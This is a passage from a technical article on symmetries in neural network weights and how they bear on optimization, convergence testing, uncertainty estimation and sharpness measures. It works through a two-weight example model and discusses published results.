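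The change per step is proportional to η², but covering a given training time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total drift should be roughly proportional to η when the steps are small. In *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, Medeiros (2026) derives a formula for this drift in ReLU networks and finds that it is roughly proportional to η with the usual classification loss. Du and colleagues proved that when a low-rank matrix is learned as a product of two factors, the imbalance stays small throughout training if the step size shrinks fast enough.

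With a fixed step size, training often drives the largest curvature up to about 2/η, where the weights begin to oscillate across the valley. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, studied it with equations for the smooth path through the middle of the oscillation. In the two-weight model, the oscillation shrinks the imbalance, which then freezes once the oscillation stops, usually before it reaches zero. The curvature at a solution is √(h² + 4) for imbalance h, so a stable endpoint requires

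|h| ≤ 2√(1/η² − 1).

This limit bounds the final imbalance but does not always predict it. Three runs with η between 0.90 and 0.96 ended at the limit, which is 0.97 for η = 0.90 and 0.58 for η = 0.96. The run with η = 0.6 in the table overshot so strongly at the start that it ended far below its limit of 2.67.

Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis also trained products of two matrices with three conserved quantities. The weights oscillated in only one direction at a time, but that direction turned during training, and no fixed combination of the three quantities stayed constant. For ReLU networks, their explicit formula holds only until the oscillation switches a neuron on or off, which happened within ten steps.

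Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, found a similar pattern in deeper networks. From small starting weights, gradient flow reached nearly balanced layers. The largest curvature was at most a constant times the lowest value any solution can have, and the constant did not depend on width or depth. From large starting weights, gradient descent ended with this curvature at about 2/η. All the solutions in their setting compute the same function, so reaching a flatter one cannot improve predictions.

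### What weight decay changes

Adding an L2 penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss adds −λa and −λb to the rates of change of the weights. The imbalance a² − b² then decays as e^(−2λt) under gradient flow. In gradient descent with step size η, each step multiplies the imbalance by (1 − ηλ)² − η²g², where g is the derivative of the unpenalized loss with respect to the product ab.

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the imbalance halves about every 350 steps. Starting from (2.058, 0.486), the weights move along the valley to about (1.01, 0.98) in 2,000 steps. For most of that movement, the product falls from about 0.996 to 0.990, so the outputs barely change.

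The penalty on squared weights leaves only one possible scale for a ReLU neuron. For a pair of matrices U and V in linear or attention layers, it drives UᵀU − VᵀV to zero but doesn't determine their rotation, because rotations change neither the function nor the sum of squared weights. If the matrices keep full rank, each pair in a GPT-2 head still has 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 free directions. Across GPT-2 small, the attention weights can move in 1,179,648 directions without changing the function. The penalty removes 599,040 of these and leaves 580,608.

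A simple idealisation of Adam moves every weight at the same speed, against the sign of its gradient. While a and b are positive, they rise or fall together, so a − b stays constant instead of a² − b². From (2, 0), training ends at (2.414, 0.414), and the imbalance a² − b² grows from 4 to 5.66. The growing query–key imbalance in Pythia therefore does not contradict the conservation law, which does not apply to Adam.

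How the decay enters Adam also matters. With AdamW, a − b decays in the idealised model as e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times η. At the typical values η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, it halves in about 23,000 steps. In the older method, Adam rescales the decay along with the gradients. When batch noise dominates, the typical size of the gradient for a is proportional to b, and vice versa. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, Adam therefore shrinks a 100 times as fast as b, relative to their sizes. This removes imbalance faster than AdamW, but the rate depends on the gradient noise as well as on λ.

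### Drift along the valley under noise

In the two-weight model, the rule for finite steps holds exactly for every random batch if g is the derivative of that batch's loss with respect to ab. If the labels contain errors, g is nonzero on individual batches even when ab = 1, and each of these steps shrinks the imbalance a little. If g has a standard deviation of 0.5 at the solution and η = 0.1, the average imbalance falls by 0.25% per step and halves in about 280 steps. Reducing η to 0.01 multiplies the number of steps needed to halve the imbalance by 100, but the number needed to fit the data by only about ten, so the weights reach the valley first and then drift along it.

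Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora gave a general theory of this drift in 2021. The drift takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². If training adds fresh noise to the labels at each step, the drift lowers the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. In the two-weight model this sum is a² + b², which is smallest where the weights are balanced. In one of their examples, the data are too few to determine the function, so the drift changes the function as well as the weights. They prove that the drift leads to a target function that depends on only a few inputs.

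Whether noise restores balance depends on the kind of noise. Adding independent Gaussian noise of equal variance to a and b raises the expected values of a² and b² by the same amount, so it does not directly restore balance. The imbalance changes randomly, and its spread grows over time. If a network fits every example exactly, batch noise vanishes at the solution and the drift it causes stops.

Liu Ziyin, Hongchao Li and Masahito Ueda proved in 2023 that when a loss has a rescaling symmetry, batch noise pushes training towards a balance between the gradient fluctuations of the two sides. In the two-weight model, the balanced weights have equal absolute values. They also calculated the long-run (stationary) distribution of the weights for simple linear networks in which each input has its own chain of weights. It differs from the distribution that constant Gaussian noise would produce.

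Tests on larger networks support parts of this account. In *Neural Mechanics* (2020), Kunin and colleagues derived equations for how momentum, weight decay, noise and finite step sizes change the quantities that gradient flow would conserve. For VGG-16, an image classifier, the equations describe 12,751 combinations of weights, and the researchers tested such predictions in experiments.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* tests the conservation laws on a small language model with six attention layers, trained on Shakespeare's plays for 20,000 steps of plain gradient descent on random batches, without weight decay. As a control, it also tracks sums such as W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K, which no law conserves. For the query–key pairs, the differences covered by the laws mostly drifted less than the sums. For the value–output pairs in two layers, this was true only for the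 first 5,000 steps. The conservation laws are thus a better guide to the early part of a long run than to its endpoint, even without Adam.

### Symmetric points that attract training

A symmetry leaves some points unchanged, such as (0, 0) in the two-weight model or weights that make two neurons identical. Gradient descent alone cannot break the symmetry at these points, and Ziyin showed in 2024 that strong weight decay or gradient noise can make them attract nearby weights.

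Weight decay can drive the weights for weak features to zero. One example is the model a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, where the targets for the two products are 1 and 0.05, the inputs have variance 1 and the L2 penalty has strength 0.1. The first product settles at 0.9. For the second, the penalty outweighs the gain from fitting the target, so both weights go to zero and x₂ has no effect on the output.

Noise can have the same effect on a strong feature. Near (0, 0), a batch multiplies a + b by about 1 + ηc, where c is the average of input times target in that batch. Suppose c is 5 in half the batches and −3 in the other half, so its mean is the correct value, 1. With η = 0.2, the factors are 2 and 0.4. Their product is 0.8, so the weights shrink over time, although the gradient on the full dataset would make them grow. With η = 0.05, the factors are 1.25 and 0.85. Their product is about 1.06, so the weights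 grow away from zero. The stationary distribution that Ziyin and colleagues derived also has an abrupt transition of this kind.

Each type of symmetry causes a different loss of capacity. Rescaling symmetry can lead to dead neurons, rotation symmetry to matrices of lower rank, and swap symmetry to duplicate neurons. Feng Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that trained image classifiers contained both vanished and duplicate neurons, and traced them to gradient noise. This loss is useful for compression, because a smaller network could compute the same function, but it is harmful if the task needs the lost features.

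In 2024, Ziyin and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which the network adds a fixed random number to each trained weight before using it, and weight decay acts only on the trained weight. The decay then pulls the network towards a random point instead of a symmetric one. In the two-weight model, the gradient at that point is generally not zero, so a pair of weights that has decayed can start learning again.

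## Judging whether the weights have converged

Noise and weight decay can keep moving the weights along a valley after the outputs have settled, so the claim that training has converged can mean four different things:

- The loss approaches a fixed value.
- The function converges, so the output for every input approaches a fixed value.
- The orbit converges, so the weights approach one fixed orbit but may still move along it.
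- The weights themselves each approach a fixed number.

If the weights stay bounded, each of these statements implies the ones above it, but none implies the ones below it. With too few training examples to determine the function, the loss can stay at zero while the function changes. In v·tanh(wx) with v = 0, the function stays the same while w moves from one orbit to another. In the two-weight model, the weights can move from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) without leaving their orbit.

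These last two points also show why separate runs can end at different weights. Gradient flow reaches (2, 0.5) from (1.94, 0) and (0.5, 2) from (0, 1.94). Both runs converge completely and learn f(x) = x, but their final weights are 2.1 apart. Small differences in the starting weights also persist. Moving the starting point by 0.1, from (2, 0) to (2.1, 0), moves the endpoint by 0.095. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) describes the same effect for networks whose minima form surfaces, where a perturbed run ends some distance away along the flat directions.

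### What replaces an isolated minimum

Classical convergence proofs often assume that the gradient always points away from one particular solution θ*:

∇L(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ c‖θ − θ*‖² for some c > 0.

Small steps against the gradient then bring the weights closer to θ*. Fehrman, Gess and Jentzen (2019), in *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions*, point out that this condition allows only one point with zero gradient. In the two-weight model with θ* = (1, 1), the gradient is also zero at (2, 0.5), so the left side is 0 there while the right side is 1.25c, and the condition fails for every positive c.

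Local convergence proofs make a weaker assumption, that the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues at the minimum, but this fails in every valley. Without it, gradient descent can converge more slowly. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2023) gives the example of x⁴, whose second derivative is zero at the minimum. Gradient descent on x⁴ removes a smaller and smaller fraction of the remaining loss at each step.

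The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality avoids naming a particular solution. It requires a constant μ > 0 such that

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*),

where L* is the minimal loss. The gradient must therefore be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum. Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published the condition in 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, look back on their own 2016 paper, which gave it its present name.

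In the two-weight model, ‖∇L‖² is (ab − 1)²(a² + b²), so

½‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)L.

The inequality therefore holds in any region where a² + b² is at least μ, for example with μ = 1 wherever ab ≥ ½. It fails at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. Karimi and colleagues explain that if the inequality holds, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum, so it cannot hold over the whole weight space of a standard network. Researchers instead prove local versions. The early ones assumed very wide layers, squared error and an exact fit to the data, and later work has relaxed all three assumptions.

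Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least 2μ(L − L*). The excess loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt). For gradient descent with step size η and largest curvature K, each step multiplies the excess loss by at most

1 − 2μη(1 − Kη/2),

provided η < 2/K. Mathematicians call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the excess loss falls along a straight line. Near (2, 0.5), both μ and K are about 4.25, so a step with η = 0.1 leaves about 33% of the excess loss.

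For losses with continuous second derivatives, Rebjock and Boumal prove that the PL inequality near a minimum is equivalent to three other conditions, apart from an arbitrarily small change in μ:

- The gradient's length is at least μ times the distance to the valley.
- The excess loss is at least μ/2 times the square of that distance.
- The valley is a smooth surface, and the Hessian's curvature is at least μ in every direction perpendicular to it.

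The last condition links convergence speed to the number of flat directions, which must equal the dimension of the valley. A product such as BA in a low-rank adapter meets this condition if the best product has the adapter's full rank and the loss, as a function of the product, curves upwards in every direction available at that rank. The line of duplicated tanh neurons does not meet it, because the line is one-dimensional but has two flat directions. The equivalence also does not cover ReLU networks at weights where the loss has a kink.

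Satisfying the inequality doesn't guarantee fast training, because μ can be tiny. Karimi and colleagues credit Francis Bach with this objection. In the networks that Kühn and Rosenow studied, most curvatures were small but not zero, and the smallest of them sets μ. If μ is a millionth of K, each step with η = 1/K is only guaranteed to remove a millionth of the excess loss, so a run could appear to have converged long before it has.

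### Why noiseless descent settles at one point

The loss can keep falling without the weights getting any closer to a minimum. Rebjock and Boumal illustrate this with the loss eˣy², which is minimal on the line y = 0, and an update that lowers x by y² and leaves y unchanged. Starting from (0, 0.1), 1,000 updates reduce the loss from 0.01 to about 0.0000005, but the point is still 0.1 from the line.

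Gradient descent near a valley with a PL inequality cannot do this, because the inequality limits how far the weights can travel. Under gradient flow, the square root of the excess loss falls at the rate

‖∇L‖²/(2√(L − L*)) ≥ √(μ/2)·‖∇L‖.

The weights move at speed ‖∇L‖. Adding up both sides over the rest of training gives

remaining path length ≤ √(2(L − L*)/μ).

At (2, 0.4) in the two-weight model, the loss is 0.02 and μ = 4.16 holds for the rest of the path, so the weights can travel at most 0.098 further. They end at (2.021, 0.495), which is 0.097 away. The remaining path length approaches zero as the loss approaches its minimum, so the weights must converge to one point rather than keep drifting along the valley. The same bound holds, up to a constant factor, for gradient descent with suitable finite steps.

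Karimi and colleagues note that Polyak proved in 1963 that the distance to this final point shrinks at a linear rate. The final point need not be the solution nearest to the start. For example, gradient flow starting at (2, 0) ends at (2.058, 0.486), but the nearest solution is (2.107, 0.475).

### Slower convergence where valleys cross

With a target of zero, the two-weight model has the loss L = ½a²b², and its two valleys are the axes, which cross at (0, 0). Again ½‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)L, but a² + b² falls to zero at the crossing, so the PL inequality fails near it for every positive μ. Rebjock and Boumal give a general reason. The gradient is zero along both axes, so the Hessian must be zero where they cross. If the PL inequality held, one curvature would be at least μ everywhere else on the axes, but a continuous curvature cannot jump from μ to zero.

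Gradient flow from (2, 1) ends well away from the crossing, and the loss takes 2.3 units of time to reach 10⁻⁶ and another 0.8 to reach 10⁻⁸. From (1, 1), the weights head straight for the crossing, and the loss is

L = ½/(1 + 2t)².

The loss takes 353 units of time to reach 10⁻⁶ and 3,535 to reach 10⁻⁸. Training that starts with a small imbalance h avoids the crossing, but it still converges slowly because the curvature at its endpoint is only |h|.

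A weaker inequality covers these points. Łojasiewicz proved that near any critical point, a loss given by convergent power series satisfies

‖∇L‖² ≥ c|L − L*|^(2θ)

for some c > 0 and some θ below 1. The PL inequality is the case θ = ½. At the crossing of the two axes θ is ¾, which gives the 1/t² decay above. The path length is still finite, so gradient flow still settles at one point, only much more slowly.

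### Momentum near a valley

Nesterov's method adds momentum to gradient descent. It first moves the weights by β times their previous step, then takes a gradient step from the new position. Near an isolated minimum with curvatures between μ and K, the best choice of step size and β multiplies the error by about 1 − 2√μ/√(3K + μ) per step. The best factor for plain gradient descent is (K − μ)/(K + μ).

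Feng and Yuan (2026) prove in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C^2 functions* that the faster rate also holds near a valley if the loss has continuous second derivatives and satisfies a local PL inequality. Here μ is the smallest nonzero curvature. For the two pairs of weights near (10, 0.1) and (1, 1), with curvatures of 100.01 and 2, gradient descent needed nearly 120 steps to reduce the error 100-fold. Nesterov's method multiplies the error by about 0.837 per step, so it needs about 26 steps.

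In their proof, Feng and Yuan first derive a rough linear rate, which is enough to show that the weights approach a single solution. They then calculate the exact rate from a linear approximation, which works because the curvatures hardly change close to that solution. In this approximation, each step multiplies the velocity along the valley by β. Momentum can therefore carry the weights further along the valley than gradient descent would, but the extra distance is finite. With β = 0.9, an initial step of 0.01 along the valley leads to at most 0.09 of further movement.

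Pengyun Yue and colleagues proved in 2023 that momentum cannot give this speedup for every function that satisfies a PL inequality globally. The two results are compatible because a smooth loss resembles a simple quadratic trough close to its valley, while functions covered by the global theorem can be far more irregular elsewhere. *A unified analysis on the speedup of accelerated gradient methods* (2025) gives another continuous-time result, showing that the excess loss decays exponentially in a momentum system with an extra damping term if the loss satisfies a PL inequality, even if it isn't convex.

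### When noise keeps the weights moving

With random batches, convergence depends on whether the noise vanishes at the solution, which it does when the network fits every example exactly. Karimi and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Sharan Vaswani and colleagues that stochastic gradient descent then keeps its linear rate under a PL inequality.

If the noise persists, the step size has to shrink. Fehrman and colleagues analyse steps proportional to n^(−ρ), where n is the step number and ρ is between ⅔ and 1. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface and that the loss has positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to it. Noise can push a run out of the region around the valley, so their theorem gives only a probability of success. Running several copies and keeping the best raises that probability. Guaranteeing a loss within ε of the minimum takes a number of steps proportional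 to ε^(−2/ρ) and a batch size proportional to ε^(4 − 4/ρ). For ρ = 0.8, making ε ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many steps, with batches ten times as large. The theorem bounds the loss and the distance to the valley, but not the movement along it.

With a constant step size, the loss can level off while the weights keep moving. In the earlier two-weight example with label noise and η = 0.01, the imbalance halves in about 28,000 steps. Weights that start at (2, 0.5) move to about (1.52, 0.66) over those steps, while their product fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

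Large networks behave similarly. *Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016) followed training paths and concluded that the weights moved far through flat regions while the loss appeared to have converged. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) reports that when training resumed on convolutional networks whose performance had already converged, neither the step size nor the distance from the starting weights went to zero. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the training loss of ResNet101, an image classifier, and Transformer-XL, a language model, stabilised although the weights did not reach points with zero gradient. None of these observations shows how much of the movement followed exact symmetries, since trained networks also have many nearly flat directions along which the function changes slightly.

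An L2 penalty can also prevent the gradient from reaching zero. For scale-invariant weights w, the penalty adds λw to a gradient that is perpendicular to w, so the total gradient has length at least λ‖w‖. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) concludes that the penalised loss has no stationary point unless these weights are zero.

### A test procedure

A useful test checks the four kinds of convergence separately, by comparing saved copies of the network from different times:

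1. Average the loss over enough batches to smooth out the noise, on both training and held-out data.
2. Choose a fixed set of inputs, including some unlike the training data, and measure how much the outputs change.
3. Compute products that the symmetries leave unchanged. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, use the outer product of its outgoing and incoming weights, vwᵀ. For an attention head without biases or rotary embeddings, use W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. For normalised weights, use their direction.
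4. Measure the distance between orbits by first balancing each copy, then choosing the swaps and rotations that bring the copies closest together.
5. Repeat the comparison at two spacings, such as 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Fluctuation around a fixed function gives similar differences at both spacings, while steady drift gives larger differences at the longer one.

In the noisy example above, the product typically differs by about 0.1 whether the weights are compared 1,000 or 10,000 steps apart. The imbalance falls from 3.75 to 3.66 after 1,000 steps and to 2.92 after 10,000, so the weights are drifting along the valley while the function only fluctuates.

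Balancing has to come first in step 4 because rescaling can make individual weights arbitrarily large. The points (100, 0.01) and (100, 0.02) are only 0.01 apart although their products are 1 and 2, and the hyperbolas they lie on get arbitrarily close further out. Minimising the distance over all rescalings would therefore give zero for two different functions. After balancing, the points are (1, 1) and (1.41, 1.41), which are 0.59 apart. Rotations and swaps don't cause this problem because they cannot stretch the weights.

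The products in step 3 can be large, but comparing them takes little compute. For matrices U and V with k columns, ‖UVᵀ‖² is the trace of (UᵀU)(VᵀV), and similar formulas give the distance between two products. In a GPT-2 head, this replaces 768 × 768 matrices with 64 × 64 ones.

| Loss | Outputs | Products | Raw weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Moving | Drift along an orbit |
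| Steady | Steady | Moving | Moving | Redundant neurons, or test inputs that miss the change |
| Steady | Moving | Moving | Moving | The function is changing where the loss does not constrain it |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | The weights have converged, or training is on a plateau |

Continuing training from slightly perturbed weights helps distinguish the two explanations in the last row, because a perturbation can speed up escape from a plateau.

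Tracking outputs has some theoretical support. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) studies training whose weights never settle, and reports that some measures of the learned function can still converge in distribution, regardless of the starting weights. The analysis assumes that long-run averages of the loss do not depend on the starting weights.

In *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Miyagawa (2026) conjectures that quantities corrected for symmetry are better than raw norms for monitoring transformers. The underlying theory assumes that the average motion and the noise in the quotient space depend only on the position there. The two-weight model violates this assumption under ordinary gradient descent, because the product moves at a speed proportional to a² + b². The product alone is therefore enough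 to judge whether the function has stopped changing, but predicting how fast it will change next also requires a² + b².

### Standard errors

A standard error measures how far an estimated weight might be from its true value. In classical theory, estimates from n independent examples are approximately normally distributed around the true weights, with covariance F⁻¹/n, where F is the Fisher matrix. The standard errors are the square roots of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries. In the two-weight model, F is zero along the valley, so F⁻¹ does not exist. More data does not help, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) fit any data equally well.

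Adding a small constant δ to the diagonal gives finite standard errors, but they depend mostly on δ. With 10,000 examples, the standard error along the valley is 0.32 for δ = 0.001 and 3.2 for δ = 0.00001. The standard error of the product is 1/√n, or 0.01, at every point of the valley and for any sufficiently small δ.

Bastani (2024), in *Asymptotic Normality of Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Sensing via Riemannian Geometry*, proves a theorem based on this idea for estimating a symmetric matrix of known rank k, written as θθᵀ. Rotating the columns of θ leaves θθᵀ unchanged, so the proof compares the estimate with the closest rotation of the true θ and ignores directions that only rotate θ. In the remaining directions the Hessian is invertible, and the estimation error is asymptotically normal, as in the usual theory. The theorem requires a correctly specified model and an estimate already near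 a true solution. It does not cover neural networks or products of two different matrices.

Choosing a representative of each orbit gives standard errors for individual weights, but they depend on the choice. With 10,000 examples and errors measured only across the valley, the weight a has a standard error of 0.005 at (1, 1) and 0.00001 at (10, 0.1). Reporting uncertainty for products or predictions is safer, but even the formulas for those uncertainties fail at dead or duplicated neurons, where the quotient space is not smooth.

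### Bayesian sampling

Bayesian methods need no inverse of F, but an unbounded orbit causes a different problem. Suppose the prior is flat, giving equal weight to all values of a and b. For positive a, one can describe each point by its product p = ab and its position along the orbit, s = ln a. The area element da db equals dp ds, and with Gaussian noise of unit variance the likelihood is proportional to e^(−n(p − p̂)²/2), where p̂ is the best-fitting product. The total posterior mass is therefore

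∫ds × ∫e^(−n(p − p̂)²/2)dp.

The second integral is finite, but s runs from −∞ to ∞, so the total is infinite. The posterior is therefore improper, meaning no constant can normalise it into a probability distribution, however much data there is.

A Gaussian prior on the weights makes the posterior proper, but the data still provide no information about the position along the orbit. With a prior standard deviation of 10 and a product close to 1, the size of *a* is spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale between about 0.1 and 10. Collecting more data narrows the range of the product but not this spread.

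Symmetry also makes the usual checks on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior by a long random walk, misleading. A common diagnostic, R̂, compares the variation between several chains with the variation within each one. Values near 1 suggest that the chains agree. If a averages 1 in one chain and −1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each, R̂ for a is about 3, which normally indicates that the chains have not converged. Yet both chains may sample the product well around 1, giving an R̂ close to 1 for every prediction. Averaging the raw weights across these chains gives a model near (0, 0), whose output is close to zero.

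Computing R̂ for predictions and invariant products avoids these false alarms. A value near 1 still does not prove that the chains have found every function that fits the data, because all of them may have missed the same region.

Sampling only one representative of each orbit can avoid much of the duplication. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 example by Jonas Gregor Wiese and colleagues, who restrict the posterior to one of the copies that neuron swaps and sign flips produce. In 2024, Olivier Laurent and colleagues examined image classifiers and found that both swaps and rescalings obscure the structure of the posterior over weights.

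For continuous symmetries, the restriction must also preserve the intended prior. If one samples only balanced weights (a = b) with a flat prior on a, the product p = a² has a prior density proportional to 1/√p, which favours small products. To get a flat prior on p, the sampler has to multiply the density of a by 2a.

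## Measuring the sharpness of a minimum

A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they don't. Researchers have long hypothesised that networks at flat minima generalise better, meaning they make smaller errors on data they were not trained on. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) traces this hypothesis to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued in 1997 that low-curvature regions correspond to simpler models, which should overfit less. In 2017, Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that large-batch training tends to end in sharper minima than small-batch training.

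The two-weight model shows why this hypothesis is hard to state precisely. The curvature across its valley, a² + b², grows without limit as the weights become more unequal, but every point along the valley floor has the same test error.

### The rescaling argument

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this observation into a general argument about ReLU networks. They examined three ways of defining flatness:

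- the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its value there
- the curvature, summarised by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or its trace (the sum of the eigenvalues)
- the largest rise in the loss within a distance ε of the minimum.

The region of low loss around every minimum where no layer is zero has infinite volume, so volume can't distinguish between these minima. In the two-weight model, this region is a band around the hyperbola that continues forever in both directions.

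Rescaling can make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large. Multiplying one layer by c and the next by 1/c divides the second derivatives with respect to the first layer's weights by c² and multiplies those for the second layer by c². A nonzero Hessian at a minimum has at least one positive diagonal entry, so a suitable c makes the largest eigenvalue exceed any given number. Counting the large eigenvalues doesn't solve the problem, because in a deep network whose Hessian has rank r and whose smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can make at least r − n eigenvalues arbitrarily large at once.

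The third definition fails when rescaling shrinks a layer until its norm equals ε. The ball of radius ε around the rescaled weights then contains a point where that layer is zero, which makes the output constant. For example, a ball of radius 0.1 around (10, 0.1) contains (10, 0), where the loss is ½. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar failure for a version that searches only a random subspace of the ball.

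A model's sharpness can be arbitrary even without a symmetry. The model f(x) = wx fits the target x only at w = 1, where the loss has curvature 1. Writing w as 10u changes the curvature to 100, although the model can still compute exactly the same functions.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument proves that raw sharpness is not a property of the function, but sharpness may still be useful for comparing the networks that training produces. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among minima found by standard training, the flatter ones have tended to generalise better.

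The two-weight model shows when such a comparison could work. The curvature at a solution is √(h² + 4p²), where p is the product of the weights and h is their imbalance. If every run ends with the same imbalance, runs with larger |p| have higher curvature, and p is a property of the function. If the imbalances differ, a solution with smaller |p| can have the higher curvature. For example, a solution with p = 1 and h = 4 has curvature 4.47, while one with p = 2 and h = 0 has curvature 4. Training settings affect the imbalance, so when runs use different settings, a difference in curvature may reflect how the weights represent the function rather than the function itself.

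### Measuring changes relative to the weights

The simplest repair multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, define the measure for layer l as

κ = ‖w_l‖² · λ_max(H_l),

where H_l is the Hessian for that layer's weights alone and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue. Multiplying the layer by c multiplies the first factor by c² and divides the second by c². In the two-weight model, κ for the weight a is a²b², which is 1 everywhere on the valley.

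Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in 16 set-ups, nine times each. A version of their measure that uses the Hessian's trace instead of its largest eigenvalue, applied to the last hidden layer, correlated at 0.91 with the gap between test and training error. They then rescaled the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25. Their measure did not change, but the raw Hessian measures then correlated only very weakly with the gap. The set-ups differed in batch size, step size and starting weights, so the 0.91 correlation may partly reflect those differences rather than an effect of flatness itself.

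This measure corrects for rescaling whole layers but not single neurons. For single neurons, Petzka and colleagues propose wᵀHw, where w is the vector of one neuron's weights and H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to w.

Some evidence also comes from experiments that change flatness directly. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes a study of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. A related measure, relative flatness, consistently predicted when this happened, and adding a training term that pushed networks away from flat solutions delayed it significantly. The delay is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the added term may also have slowed learning in other ways.

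Another repair, adaptive sharpness, lets each weight change in proportion to its own size. *ASAM* (2021) uses it both as a measure and as a training objective. In its simplest form it is

S = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with Σ(δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ².

With ρ = 0.1, the worst perturbation in the two-weight model raises each weight by 7.07%. The product becomes 1.146 and the loss becomes 0.0107, whether the starting point is (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

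Rescaling the weights doesn't change adaptive sharpness, but rotating them can. Suppose two 2 × 2 matrices U and V have loss ½‖UVᵀ − I‖². At U = V = I, the off-diagonal weights are zero and so cannot change, and the adaptive sharpness for ρ = 0.1 is again 0.0107. Rotating the rows of both matrices by 45 degrees leaves UVᵀ unchanged, but all the weights become ±0.707 and the adaptive sharpness falls to 0.0053. The raw curvature is the same at both points because rotations preserve distances. An attention head has both rescaling and rotation symmetries, so neither raw nor adaptive sharpness is invariant under all of its symmetries.

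During training, ASAM estimates the worst perturbation from one gradient, then updates the weights using the gradient at the perturbed point. According to *Do Sharpness-based Optimizers Improve Generalization in Medical Image Analysis?* (2024), scaling the perturbation by the weights adds almost no computation compared with the original method, SAM, which uses a fixed radius. But at an exact minimum the gradient is zero and gives no direction, so measuring sharpness there requires a search over several steps.

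The evidence on adaptive sharpness is mixed. *SAMSON* (2022) describes it as more closely correlated with generalisation than fixed-radius sharpness. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several versions, mostly on transformers, in settings including training on ImageNet from scratch and fine-tuning the language model BERT. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some experiments and hurt it in others. In several cases, sharper networks consistently had lower error on data from a different distribution, the opposite of what the flatness hypothesis predicts.

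### Geodesic sharpness

da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, attribute the weak results for transformers to the attention symmetries that adaptive sharpness ignores. Their measure works on the quotient space, in four steps:

1. Choose a metric, a rule for the size of a small weight change, that gives matching changes the same size at equivalent weights.
2. Keep only the changes that are perpendicular to the orbit under this metric. These are called horizontal.
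3. From each horizontal starting velocity ξ of size at most ρ, follow a geodesic γ for one unit of time. A geodesic is the metric's counterpart of a straight line, a path with zero acceleration.
4. Record the largest rise in the loss, averaged over batches of data.

For each batch, the quantity to compute is

S = max L(γ_ξ(1)) − L(γ_ξ(0)), over all horizontal ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ρ.

For the two-weight model, one suitable metric defines the squared size of a change (δa, δb) as (δa/a)² + (δb/b)². Horizontal changes alter both weights by the same proportion B, and the geodesic is (ae^(Bt), be^(Bt)). With ρ = 0.1, B is 0.0707, the product rises to 1.152 and the sharpness is 0.0115 everywhere on the valley. Replacing e^B with its first-order approximation 1 + B gives the adaptive sharpness, 0.0107. da Silva and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness is a first-order approximation more generally, and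 they found that the higher-order terms were crucial for recovering a correlation with generalisation.

For an attention head, the corresponding squared size of a change (δQ, δK) to the query and key matrices is

tr[(W_QᵀW_Q)⁻¹δQᵀδQ] + tr[(W_KᵀW_K)⁻¹δKᵀδK],

where tr is the trace. It does not change under any invertible k × k transformation between the two matrices, so the measure removes both rescalings and rotations. The inverses exist only if the matrices have full column rank. Trained heads need not meet this condition exactly, so da Silva and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonals, which did not affect their results when it was small enough.

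The chosen symmetries must match the architecture. Attention heads with rotary position embeddings have far fewer symmetries, so using this metric for them would exclude some perturbations that raise the loss.

Da Silva and colleagues tested their measure on large vision transformers and language models and reported a stronger correlation with generalisation than any they had seen before. They use Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of networks. It is 1 if the sharper network in each pair always has the larger generalisation gap and −1 if it always has the smaller one. A strong negative correlation would make sharpness a useful predictor but would contradict the flatness hypothesis.

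### The choice of metric

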